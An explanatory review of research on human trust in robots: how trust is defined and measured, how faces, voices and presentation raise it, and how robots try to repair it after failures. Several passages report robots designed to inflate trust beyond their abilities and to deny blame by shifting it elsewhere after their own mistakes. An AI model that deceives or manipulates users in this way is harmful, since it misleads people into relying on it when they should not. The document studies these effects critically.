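# How robots are designed to raise, lower or calibrate human trust, and how they persuade and command

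## Trust in a robot: definitions and measurement

Trust in robots is studied in human–robot interaction, the field concerned with how people work and live with robots. The research grew out of earlier work on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Researchers ask what makes people trust a robot, whether the robot deserves that trust, and what people then do, including when the robot gives them advice or orders. The subject matters more as robots move into homes and workplaces. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes, and name Tesla, Figure and 1X among the companies developing robots for human surroundings. Social robots, unlike most vacuum cleaners, interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals. In a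 generative social robot, a large language model produces the speech in place of a script.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit of automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use both cases to argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust than people already have.

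### What the terms mean

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here a robot, will help achieve the person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 experiments with robots from 2018 and 2019 and found this definition among the most widely cited. Lee and See distinguish attitudes from intentions and behaviour, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of taking the risk. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

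Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that chain, means leaving a task or decision to the robot. It comes in degrees. For automated driving, *How Can I Trust You?* counts both keeping the automation on and watching the road less as reliance. Compliance is doing what a robot asks, suggests or orders, for whatever reason. A hotel guest who steps aside when a luggage robot asks for room has complied, though perhaps not out of trust.

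A robot's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task and setting. Pagliarani and colleagues add that it should hold for bystanders as well as direct users. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's ability and intentions warrant, and undertrust is less. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, and undertrust, which they call distrust, to disuse, where people reject a capable machine.

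### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe good trust by three properties, including calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the robot can do in the task at hand. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes levels of ability. Suppose one robot succeeds 60% of the time and another 90%, and a user expects 75% from each. The user is right on average but trusts both robots equally, so that trust doesn't help in choosing between them.

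Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular tasks and situations. With high functional specificity, a person trusts a robot to fetch a cup but doubts that it can pour hot tea. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the situation, so a person trusts a delivery robot on dry pavement but stops trusting it in snow. Law and Scheutz describe two experiments from 2018 in which participants watched a robot do some tasks and then rated their trust in it for tasks they had not seen it do. Trust carried over more to similar tasks than to dissimilar ones, and more readily to simple tasks than to difficult ones.

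A trusting disposition differs from overtrust. Lee and See report an experiment on automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at matching their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more study.

### When reliance pays

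Calibrated trust does not by itself tell a person whether to rely on the robot. That also depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the robot succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it fails, and *V* the value of doing the task oneself. Relying on the robot brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *V* when

*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

For example, a robot that carries things to the table might be 70% reliable, with *V* = 0 and *G* = 10. If it is carrying crystal glasses and a failure loses 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. The robot is below that threshold, and relying on it loses 5 on average. If it is carrying plastic cups and a failure loses 5, the threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33, and relying on it gains 5.5 on average. A user with the same calibrated trust in both tasks should therefore rely on the robot for the cups but not for the glasses.

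The threshold also depends on the user's own skill. If *V* for the plastic cups rises from 0 to 6 because the user is quick at the task and enjoys it, the threshold rises to 11/15, about 0.73, and the 70% robot is no longer worth using. Resolution matters most when the threshold lies between the success rates of the available robots. With the crystal glasses, the 90% robot brings an average gain of 5 and the 60% robot an average loss of 10, so a user who expects 75% from each rejects both and misses the gain from the better one. With the cups and *V* at 0, both robots are well above the threshold, so the same mistake does not lead the user to wrongly reject either.

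Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, cite a definition of overtrust that closely fits this rule. Under that definition, a person misunderstands the risk by underestimating the loss, the chance that the robot will err, or both. A display of the robot's failure rate may help someone who puts *p* too high, because that person has misjudged the robot. Someone who puts *L* too low may understand the robot well but not have noticed that the glasses are crystal.

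The rule simplifies by treating success as all or nothing and assuming that the person who decides also bears the loss. It also leaves out supervision, which can reduce *L* but requires attention. Aroyo and colleagues attribute the Tesla crash that killed the driver Joshua Brown to overtrust, because he did not take back control although the car had signalled that he should. Such a car drives nearly every mile without trouble, so *p* is close to 1, but with a life at stake the threshold is even closer to 1 unless somebody is watching the road.

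### Ability, honesty and goodwill

People care whether a robot is honest and on their side, as well as whether it does its job well. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These roughly match ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people. Law and Scheutz distinguish performance-based trust, which is trust that a robot is reliable and capable, from relation-based trust, which is trust that it will be sincere and ethical as a social agent. In their example, a nursing home might welcome a robot as a companion but not let it sort a resident's pills.

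Aroyo and colleagues say that current social robots are not intentional agents, and that any deception by them is a by-product of human design. If so, trust in a robot's goodwill is ultimately trust in its designers and its deployer, the person or organisation that puts the robot in place and answers for it. Some users do not think this through and credit the robot itself with good intentions.

Experiments support separating trust in a robot's ability from trust in its honesty and goodwill. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle assigned 798 participants to 32 conditions that varied the robot's role, the quality in question and whether its behaviour got better or worse. The ratings best fitted two kinds of trust, one combining reliable with capable and the other ethical with sincere. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a small laboratory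 study in which a 32-centimetre humanoid violated participants' trust by design. Moral trust dropped significantly but performance trust did not. This evidence is limited because technical faults cut the sample from 24 people to 14, and the change in performance trust was close to significant (p = 0.07).

Persuasion, conformity and obedience depend on these two sorts of trust to different degrees. Persuasion is changing a person's attitude or choice through communication while leaving them free to refuse. Conformity is changing one's own answer or action to match a group. Obedience is following an order because of the position of whoever gives it.

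Persuasion can draw on both sorts of trust. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish pragmatic trust in a robot's physical capabilities from epistemic trust in the information it provides, and point out that epistemic trust partly requires trust in the sender's intentions and integrity. A patient who takes a robot's advice about exercise has to assume that the advice is sound and that nobody is using the robot to sell something. Conformity draws mostly on trust in ability when an unsure person treats the group's answer as evidence, but it may need no trust when the person only wants to avoid standing out. Obedience needs the least trust of either sort, because people obey largely because of the robot's position, though they may also assume that whoever gave it that position checked that it was competent and meant well. All three kinds of influence can provoke reactance, the resistance people show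 when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened.

### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. A short, common questionnaire has four questions by Bonnie Muir, who worked on industrial automation. In the version reworded for robots, participants rate how predictable the robot's behaviour is from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations later, and how much they trust it overall. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) used these questions after each of ten rounds of a task. Participants answered each question from 0 to 10, and the average divided by 10 gave a trust value between 0 and 1. The questionnaire is quick enough to repeat, but the first three questions are about performance, the fourth is about trust in general, and none is about honesty.

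The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) covers both sorts. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain how they built it. For the current version, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into as many groups as they liked, from two to six, and named the groups themselves. About three quarters made four or more, and the names clustered around five ideas. The scale now has four items for each:

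| Sort of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Respondents rate how far each term applies to the robot, or choose "Does Not Fit". They often choose this option for simple robots, especially on the moral items. It means they don't have to make up an opinion about qualities such as integrity when rating a robot like a vacuum cleaner.

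Malle and Ullman acknowledge that scores on the five subscales tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis usually finds only the two broad factors. In the subscales' favour, the benevolence score changed more than the others when participants learned that an agent was kind. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the scale may not work reliably in real encounters, because participants in the validation studies rated robots from written descriptions.

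A trust score also needs interpretation. For *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition and biometric payment. They argue that the best score is moderate to high, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. The warning is sensible, but nobody can identify overtrust from a rating without also knowing what the system can do.

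Researchers also measure trust by observing behaviour instead of asking people about it. They count how often a person intervenes in what the robot is doing, takes over the controls, or overrides its decision. In one experiment that Law and Scheutz describe, participants worked with a robot that cleared objects off a table, and fewer interventions counted as more trust. When a robot gives advice, researchers can measure how often people follow it. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants solved visual puzzles after seeing a robot's recommendation. The robot was right on the first three, which were easy, and the researchers measured how often people followed it when it was wrong on later ones. Wrong recommendations are useful here because a person who agrees with a correct robot may simply have solved the puzzle too. Law and Scheutz found few behavioural measures of trust in a robot's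 honesty and goodwill.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) adds physiological signals as a third type of method, but describes them as hard to interpret because bodily states have no simple relation to trust.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

It matters whether a study measures trust or reliance, because trust does not guide reliance closely. Patton and Wickens (2024, *The relationship of trust and dependence*) reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation across people between trust and dependence (their word for reliance) was on average quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

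Behaviour can also show differences that trust ratings do not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, but dependence followed the aid's reliability. The ratings alone would suggest poor resolution, although people's behaviour suggests they had noticed the change. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, tracked people's eyes as a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a three-fingered gripper pointed to where they should look. People used the cues from the two hands but not from the gripper, although all three were equally reliable, and their trust ratings were not directly related to whether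 they used the cues.

The threshold rule may partly explain the mismatch. A rating can change gradually, but a decision to rely changes only when the expected chance of success crosses the threshold. If that threshold is 0.8, a user whose estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 will report more trust but still do the task alone. The stakes can also change behaviour when the robot stays the same. Law and Scheutz describe a driving simulator in which participants received a small electric shock if the automated car crashed. Those who believed that a crash would have a consequence took the controls more often, though the car drove no worse, and said they did so because they did not trust it. The number of takeovers here reflects both trust and fear of the shock.

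People may also follow a robot they rate poorly, as some did in a simulated fire evacuation. They could comply without trusting it because they are polite, defer to the experimenter or see no obvious alternative. So researchers cannot establish from compliance alone that people trusted the robot, or from ratings alone what people would do.

Short laboratory sessions also make trust harder to measure. A robot that fails one time in 20 will complete ten tasks without an error in about 60% of sessions (0.95^10), so most participants would never see it fail. Losses in a laboratory are usually small, which lowers the level of trust people need before they rely on the robot and makes reliance look more general than it would be at home with something valuable at stake. The basis of trust can also change over time. Lee and See cite work on close relationships in which trust rests first on predictability,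 then on dependability and finally on faith, and a field study of workers and new technology that found a similar order. A half-hour session with a robot probably captures only the start of this progression.

Asking people about their trust only once, at the end, loses still more information. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two questionnaires after the interaction, one with an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1, meaning that people answered its items very consistently. But the paper warns that both may miss changes in trust from moment to moment, and interprets them alongside behaviour. To capture such changes, the facial-expression study mentioned above repeated a 14-item scale at five points, and Malle and Ullman offer a ten-item version of their scale for repeated use.

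Finally, trust measurements can mislead when a hidden person controls the robot. In these Wizard of Oz studies, participants believe the robot acts by itself. The study of trust violation with the small humanoid used this method, as do many others, because researchers want to test behaviour that no robot can yet produce reliably. Aroyo and colleagues do not object to the method itself, but warn that an astute operator can lead people to credit the robot with abilities it lacks. They cite guidelines for reporting the operator's training, error rate and knowledge of the hypothesis. Without these details, readers cannot tell how much of the measured trust was due to the operator.

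## Raising trust through appearance, manner and introduction

People start to judge a robot before it has done anything for them, based on its face, its voice, how it answers them and what they have heard about it. A designer can change any of these without changing what the robot can do, so people may come to trust a robot more even though it is no more trustworthy.

### Face, body and material

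People form a first impression of someone's trustworthiness from their face in less than a tenth of a second, and there is evidence that courts convict "babyfaced" defendants less often. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) tested whether baby-like features also make a robot seem trustworthy. They used a Furhat, a robot head that projects an animated face onto a translucent mask. Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield each saw eight faces that varied in eye size (large or small), eye shape (round or narrow) and eyebrow thickness (thick or thin).

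Participants rated each face on five seven-point items, including deceptiveness, reliability and integrity. They also played a trust game, in which a player decides how many tokens to give a partner, the tokens are multiplied, and the partner chooses how many to return. Participants never learned how many tokens the robot returned, so they could judge it only by its face.

Faces with round eyes scored 4.3 on average and faces with narrow eyes scored 3.7, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People also risked significantly more money on the round-eyed faces. Larger eyes made no difference overall, and the advantage of thin eyebrows fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The face with small, round eyes and thin eyebrows did best. Some participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", and Barrow and Moore suspect they made those eyes too big.

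Answers to the five items rose and fell together, so Barrow and Moore combined them into one score. Eye shape therefore raised a score that included reliability, although no participant had seen evidence of whether the robot was reliable. The participants averaged 25 years old and came from one university, and their first impressions may not last.

Making a robot more human-like is a less dependable way to raise trust. In the pointing experiment by Merwin and colleagues, people rated the human hand as more human-like than either robot hand, but perceived human-likeness did not predict trust once the analysis included other perceived qualities. A robot that looks almost human can also repel people, which is called the uncanny valley effect. A meta-analysis co-written by MacDorman combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large effect of about one standard deviation. But it concerned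 emotional reactions, and someone who dislikes a robot's face may still trust the robot to carry a tray.

Soft materials also make robots seem safe. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. The impression is partly right, because a compliant body can reduce the force of a collision. But a soft robot can still hurt someone if it moves fast or suddenly releases energy stored in its flexible parts, and people can't judge either risk from its surface.

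### Voice, movement and responsiveness

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) reviews experiments on voice, movement and other social cues. In some of them, people found a human voice more credible than a synthetic one, and a robot with a standard British accent more credible than robots with regional accents. But in one experiment, people were less willing to disclose private information to a computer agent whose face and voice did not match, such as one with a machine-like face and a human voice. Gestures also made a better impression when their meaning matched what the robot was saying.

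Gaze can influence people without making them trust the robot. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot's gaze made participants feel moral pressure and encouraged them to donate, perhaps only because they felt watched.

Responsiveness is harder to study, because a robot that responds well may also be more useful. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration*, the pilot published in March 2026, illustrates the difficulty. Twenty-nine people worked with Misty II, a small mobile robot that held spoken conversations without a hidden operator controlling it, to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. In the first task, Misty knew which of 24 suspects was guilty but could answer only yes-or-no questions. In the second, participants searched technical logs for the missing robot's location, while Misty could offer only general advice.

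The reactive version of the Misty robot answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The responsive version also encouraged people, acknowledged their frustration and offered help without being asked. The main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of exchanges. Among the other 24 people, the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on one trust scale and the reactive robot scored 39. On a second scale, they scored 77 and 59. Overall task accuracy did not differ reliably, at 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the reactive one.

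The pilot attributes the extra trust to the quality of the interaction, since the two groups did about equally well. But the responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the reactive one, and made fewer unhelpful contributions. In the first task, which depended on the robot, 64% of the responsive robot's partners found the culprit, compared with 30% of the reactive robot's. This difference was not significant with so few people (p = 0.10), but it is large enough that participants may have trusted the responsive robot partly because it helped them more.

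The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the analysis included all 29 people, the estimated advantage fell by about half, to around 7 points on each scale, and the range of plausible values included zero. Assignment was only partly random, because replacements took absentees' slots. The pilot is a reason to run a larger experiment, preferably one that varies encouragement while keeping the amount of practical help the same.

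### Physical presence

A robot seems to have more influence in the room than on a screen. Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, asked people to move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. Participants cooperated with ordinary requests in both cases, but they were more likely to follow an odd request, to put books in the bin, when the robot was physically present. The researchers treated this request as a test of trust, since a person who throws away good books may be assuming that the robot has a reason. But participants may also have complied because it's more awkward to refuse a robot standing in front of them.

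Reviews disagree in part about the effects of physical presence. *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they shared a space with the user than when they appeared on a screen. It recorded the direction of the effects but did not pool their sizes. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues later pooled 34 studies and found no significant difference in how human-like robots seemed, how socially present they felt or how engaged people were. Trust was not one of these outcomes, and results varied between studies. Physical presence may therefore change what people do more than how they rate the robot, though no single experiment here settles this.

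### Name, role and reputation

There is less evidence on names and roles. Xu and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers labelled one television set a specialist and another a generalist. The specialist showed only news or only entertainment. People liked the specialist more and thought it better in its field. A robot introduced as a medication assistant might gain from its title in the same way, before anyone has checked its work.

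A name can also be a result of trust rather than a cause. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions a bomb disposal unit that called its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts because it had performed so well. In the Misty pilot, both versions gave their name at the start, so the name cannot explain the difference between them.

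A robot's reputation affects people's trust before they have used it themselves. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) lists reputation among the main influences on trust in robots, and notes that people also judge performance from demonstrations. According to Hancock and colleagues, some military robots never left their boxes because soldiers had heard bad things about them or thought they looked too complicated.

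Demonstration videos can mislead even when the footage is genuine. Suppose a robot folds a shirt successfully in 30% of attempts, and its maker films ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so the maker will almost certainly have a successful clip to publish. Viewers who see only that clip learn that the robot can fold a shirt, but they would need the results of all ten attempts to estimate how often it succeeds.

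### Appearance compared with performance

Hancock and colleagues tried to measure how much such cues affect trust compared with the robot's performance. They found 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010 and used 10 papers for an analysis of correlations and 11 for an analysis of experiments. They separated performance, such as reliability and failure rate, from attributes, such as human-likeness, personality and how close the robot is to the user. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues published an update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, in 2021. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) lists correlations from that update and uses them to check a computer model.

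In the table, *r* is a correlation, and *d* is the difference between experimental groups in standard deviations.

| Influence on trust | *r*, 2011 | *d*, 2011 | *r*, 2021 update, as listed by Kalluri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 0.71 (2 studies) | 0.60 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 (8 studies) | 0.45 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 (2 studies) | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Environment and task | 0.11 | 0.47 (5 studies) | 0.17 to 0.27 |

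In the 2011 correlations, performance accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared) and attributes for almost none. Attributes have a much larger effect in the experiments, possibly because experimenters can make two robots look or behave very differently while keeping their performance the same, whereas the robots in correlational studies may differ little in appearance. The experimental figure for performance (0.71) is higher than the one for attributes (0.47), but it comes from only two studies, so it is weak evidence that performance matters more.

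In Kalluri's figures for the update, performance still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. The figures need some caution, partly because Kalluri gives the number of studies as 69 in one passage and 142 in another. The larger number adds up the counts for six categories, so it may include some studies more than once. Kalluri also counts transparency and predictability as attributes, and users learn more about a robot's abilities from these than from round eyes. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* reports that the update still found robot factors more important than human ones, but that human factors now mattered too.

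The newer meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues pooled 44 effect sizes on trust from 4,147 people. Social cues had only a small effect on average, but changes to a robot's face or movement had medium to large effects. This fits the Furhat result and suggests that a few cues can work well even when the average effect of "attributes" is low.

Pagliarani and colleagues go further, saying that meta-analyses show trust increasingly depends on a robot's form, personality and human-likeness instead of its measured performance. If Kalluri's list is right, the figures support a growing role for these traits, but they don't show that the traits have replaced performance, which has the larger effect in both the 2011 analysis and the update. However, people seeing a robot for the first time have no performance to observe, and most of this research measured trust after people had watched or worked with one.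 It may therefore understate how much looks matter to someone deciding whether to buy a robot.

### The expectation gap

Pagliarani and colleagues describe an expectation gap between what people think a robot can do and what it can actually do. It can run in either direction, and a simple model shows why one direction is easier to correct than the other. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of its tasks, and its looks and publicity count for as much with a new user as ten observed tasks. A user who expects 90% then starts as if the robot had succeeded nine times out of ten. After *m* tasks at the true rate, the user's estimate is

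(9 + 0.6*m*) / (10 + *m*).

If this user needs a success rate above 80% before relying on the robot, the user's estimate drops to 80% after five tasks, two of them failures. A second user expects a success rate of 30% and needs only 50%. The robot is good enough for the second user, who never tries it and so never gets the experience that corrected the first user's mistake.

Real people may not adjust so smoothly. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which high expectations led to sharper disappointment when faults appeared, and add that trust recovers slowly after bad events. The first user might therefore come to expect less than 60% and abandon a robot that would have been useful for easier jobs. Others may keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail. Users who overestimate a robot can end up in physical contact they did not expect, while underestimating it usually means that a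 useful function goes unused.

Makers can reduce disappointment by promising less. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less disappointed and judged the robot more favourably when researchers had set their expectations low. But the participants would have met the robot whatever they expected. At home, someone who expects little may leave it in the box, as the soldiers did. A maker can avoid this by showing what the robot does well and how often it fails, so that people have a reason to try it and fewer surprises when they do.

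### Borrowed trust and the case for comfort

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that makers of home robots now lead people to overestimate the robots on a large scale. These companies lead with expressive faces, plush or textile surfaces and curated videos, which build trust before buyers have seen what the robot can do. Decades of fiction have taught audiences to associate large eyes and soft features with kindness, and an armoured humanoid shape with competence. Pagliarani and colleagues call the resulting trust "borrowed, not earned", and note that other researchers have described cuteness in home robots as a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their interests.

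The experiments make part of this charge plausible. Eye shape alone changed how people rated a robot that had done nothing, including how reliable they thought it was. But a slightly higher rating in a laboratory does not demonstrate misplaced reliance at home. Establishing that would require evidence about what owners of these products believe and do.

Making people comfortable with a robot is arguably a legitimate aim in itself. A patient who flinches from a safe robot has misjudged it, and may spill the cup it is handing over. Pagliarani and colleagues largely accept this. They divide trust calibration into two layers, one for beliefs about what the robot can do and one for how comfortable people feel with it, and they want both to match the robot. In their example, a humanoid hands water to a hospital patient, and the handover must be comfortable as well as safe. They object to a friendly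 face because it may affect both layers at once, so that a person who feels at ease also assumes the robot is capable.

A long-term study could show how often this happens. Researchers could give households robots with the same hardware and software, and randomly assign some an expressive face and a polished introduction and others a plain version. Over a year, they would ask users to estimate how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks and compare their estimates with its record. They would also track comfort, accidents and which tasks people leave to the robot. The study would have to include households that stop using the robot, because those that continue are likely to be the satisfied ones. It would also have to run well beyond the first weeks to give the novelty time to wear off.

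The case for comfort would be strong if both groups came to judge the robot's abilities equally well and the expressive version still made people more comfortable. Pagliarani and colleagues would be right to worry if owners of the expressive version kept relying on it for tasks it often failed, or gave up on it sooner after its first faults. They say it is an open and largely untested question whether these designs survive the first year of use.

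## Losing trust after a failure and winning it back

Any robot that works in a home or hospital will eventually drop something or go to the wrong room. Trust tends to fall more after such a failure than it rises after a success. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which trust rose gradually during correct work and fell by a larger amount after each mistake.

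*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* measured how trust changed when a robot succeeded and when it failed. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a small wall and, in a second task, counted the bricks left in storage. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 out of 100 when the robot succeeded, and fell to 57.0 when it failed. The 19.5-point drop was larger than the 11.2-point gain, even though the robot had marked its success with a happy face on its screen.

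It can be reasonable for trust to fall more after a failure than it rises after a success. Suppose a user thinks a robot is equally likely to be good, succeeding at 95% of tasks, or poor, succeeding at 60%. The user then expects it to succeed at 77.5% of tasks. One success raises this estimate to about 81%, but one failure lowers it to about 64%. The failure changes the estimate more than three times as much because a good robot rarely fails. A sharp loss of trust is therefore an overreaction only if it is larger than the failure justifies.

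### Early and late failures

Findings differ on when a failure damages trust most. In research where people switched a robot between manual and autonomous control, early drops in reliability reduced trust during the session, but the loss did not show up in a questionnaire at the end. In other research, people questioned afterwards remembered a robot as less competent and less trustworthy if its performance had got worse, and the end of the session influenced them most, followed by the beginning.

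When trust is measured may explain much of this. Suppose a user starts by expecting 75% success and gives this expectation as much weight as four observed tasks. If the robot fails its first task, the user's estimate drops from 75% to 60%. If it fails its twentieth task after 19 successes, the estimate drops only from about 96% to 92%. But if the user weighs all tasks equally, the estimate after 20 tasks with one failure is 92% whether the failure came first or last. If late failures lower the final rating more, people may be remembering recent events better, or they may suspect that the robot is wearing out.

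Early failures can still do lasting harm if the user gives up on the robot and never sees the 19 successes that would have followed.

### Apologies, promises, explanations and denials

Most research on trust repair concerns what a robot says after a failure. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, define an apology as an expression of regret, a promise as a stated intention to do better, an explanation as the reason for the failure, and a denial as a rejection of blame, often by shifting it elsewhere. The examples below come from *Robots who goof*, a University of Michigan School of Information news item about an experiment in which 164 people worked with a virtual robot that loaded boxes.

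| Repair | Example | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The robot means well despite the error |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The next attempt is more likely to succeed |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The failure had a specific cause, which may not affect other tasks |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The failure is no evidence against the robot |

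An apology gives no information about how often the robot will succeed, so it should restore faith in the robot's goodwill more than in its ability. The experiment with the foam bricks fits this. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. In the delivery task, ratings of warmth returned to the high 70s, but ratings of competence reached only the low 60s. However, every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it.

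Other experiments included a group in which the robot made no attempt to repair trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis in which Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 such experiments, with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small, and Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice.

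Results on blame are particularly mixed. Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, review research in which an apology that accepted blame worked best after the robot made a reasoning error. But Webb and colleagues cite a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) describes a game in which denial also restored trust. However, *Would You Trust Me Now* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which denial sometimes did worse than no attempt to repair trust.

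One possible reason is that a denial works only if people believe it. A user who did not see the failure may believe a robot that says someone entered the wrong room number, but a user who watched the robot pick up the wrong box has reason to doubt its honesty as well as its skill. An experiment could test this by varying how much of the failure people see while keeping the denial the same.

### Repairing trust in a delivery robot

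*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) used an online simulation of a hospital to compare several ways of repairing trust. In each of 60 trials, participants decided whether to let a robot take medicines to patients' rooms by itself or to steer it there by remote control. They then did a counting task that stood in for sorting medicines. A robot working by itself had a 75% chance of succeeding. The analysis excludes three of the 19 participants because they had not engaged seriously with the task.

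After each failure, the robot gave one of four messages. A short explanation named a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers. A long explanation gave more detail and described a remedy, such as staff cleaning a smudged camera. In the third message, the robot apologized and promised that the mistake would not happen again. The fourth was a denial, in which the robot blamed the room information or said nobody had been there to receive the delivery.

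Mangalindan and colleagues treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and inferred it from people's choices. Their statistical model estimates how likely people in each state are to delegate a delivery, and how likely each event is to move them from one state to the other. People with high trust delegated all single-room deliveries and 91% of multi-room deliveries, while people with low trust delegated 51% and 46%, respectively. The model's trust estimates rose with participants' own trust ratings, which supports treating the hidden state as trust.

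| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery by the robot | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Participant steers the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Denial preserved high trust best but had no effect on low trust. The long explanation restored low trust better than any other message but preserved high trust less well than the short one, perhaps because it told trusting users about a defect they had not suspected. A successful delivery restored trust more often than any message. Three successes in a row would bring a person back to high trust about half the time (1 − 0.79³). But a person with low trust delegates only about half of deliveries and so has fewer chances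 to see the robot succeed.

These estimates are uncertain. Even if the 16 participants had delegated every delivery, they would have seen only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message, and the model divides those again between high and low trust. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot stayed silent after a failure, so it cannot show that any of the messages worked better than saying nothing.

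The scoring raises a more basic problem. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 whenever they steered it. In the threshold rule from the first section, *G* is 50, *L* is 100 and *V* is 30, so relying on the robot pays only if its chance of success is above

(30 + 100) / (50 + 100) ≈ 0.87.

At the actual success rate of 0.75, delegating earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points per delivery, compared with 30 for manual control. Over 60 deliveries, that is 750 points against 1,800. Restoring high trust raised the chance of delegating a single-room delivery from 0.51 to 1, which lowered the participant's expected score by about 8.6 points per delivery. Delegating saved effort, so it could still be sensible for someone who valued that effort at more than 17.5 points per delivery. But participants had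 been told to maximise their score, and by that measure delegating more after trust was repaired was a mistake.

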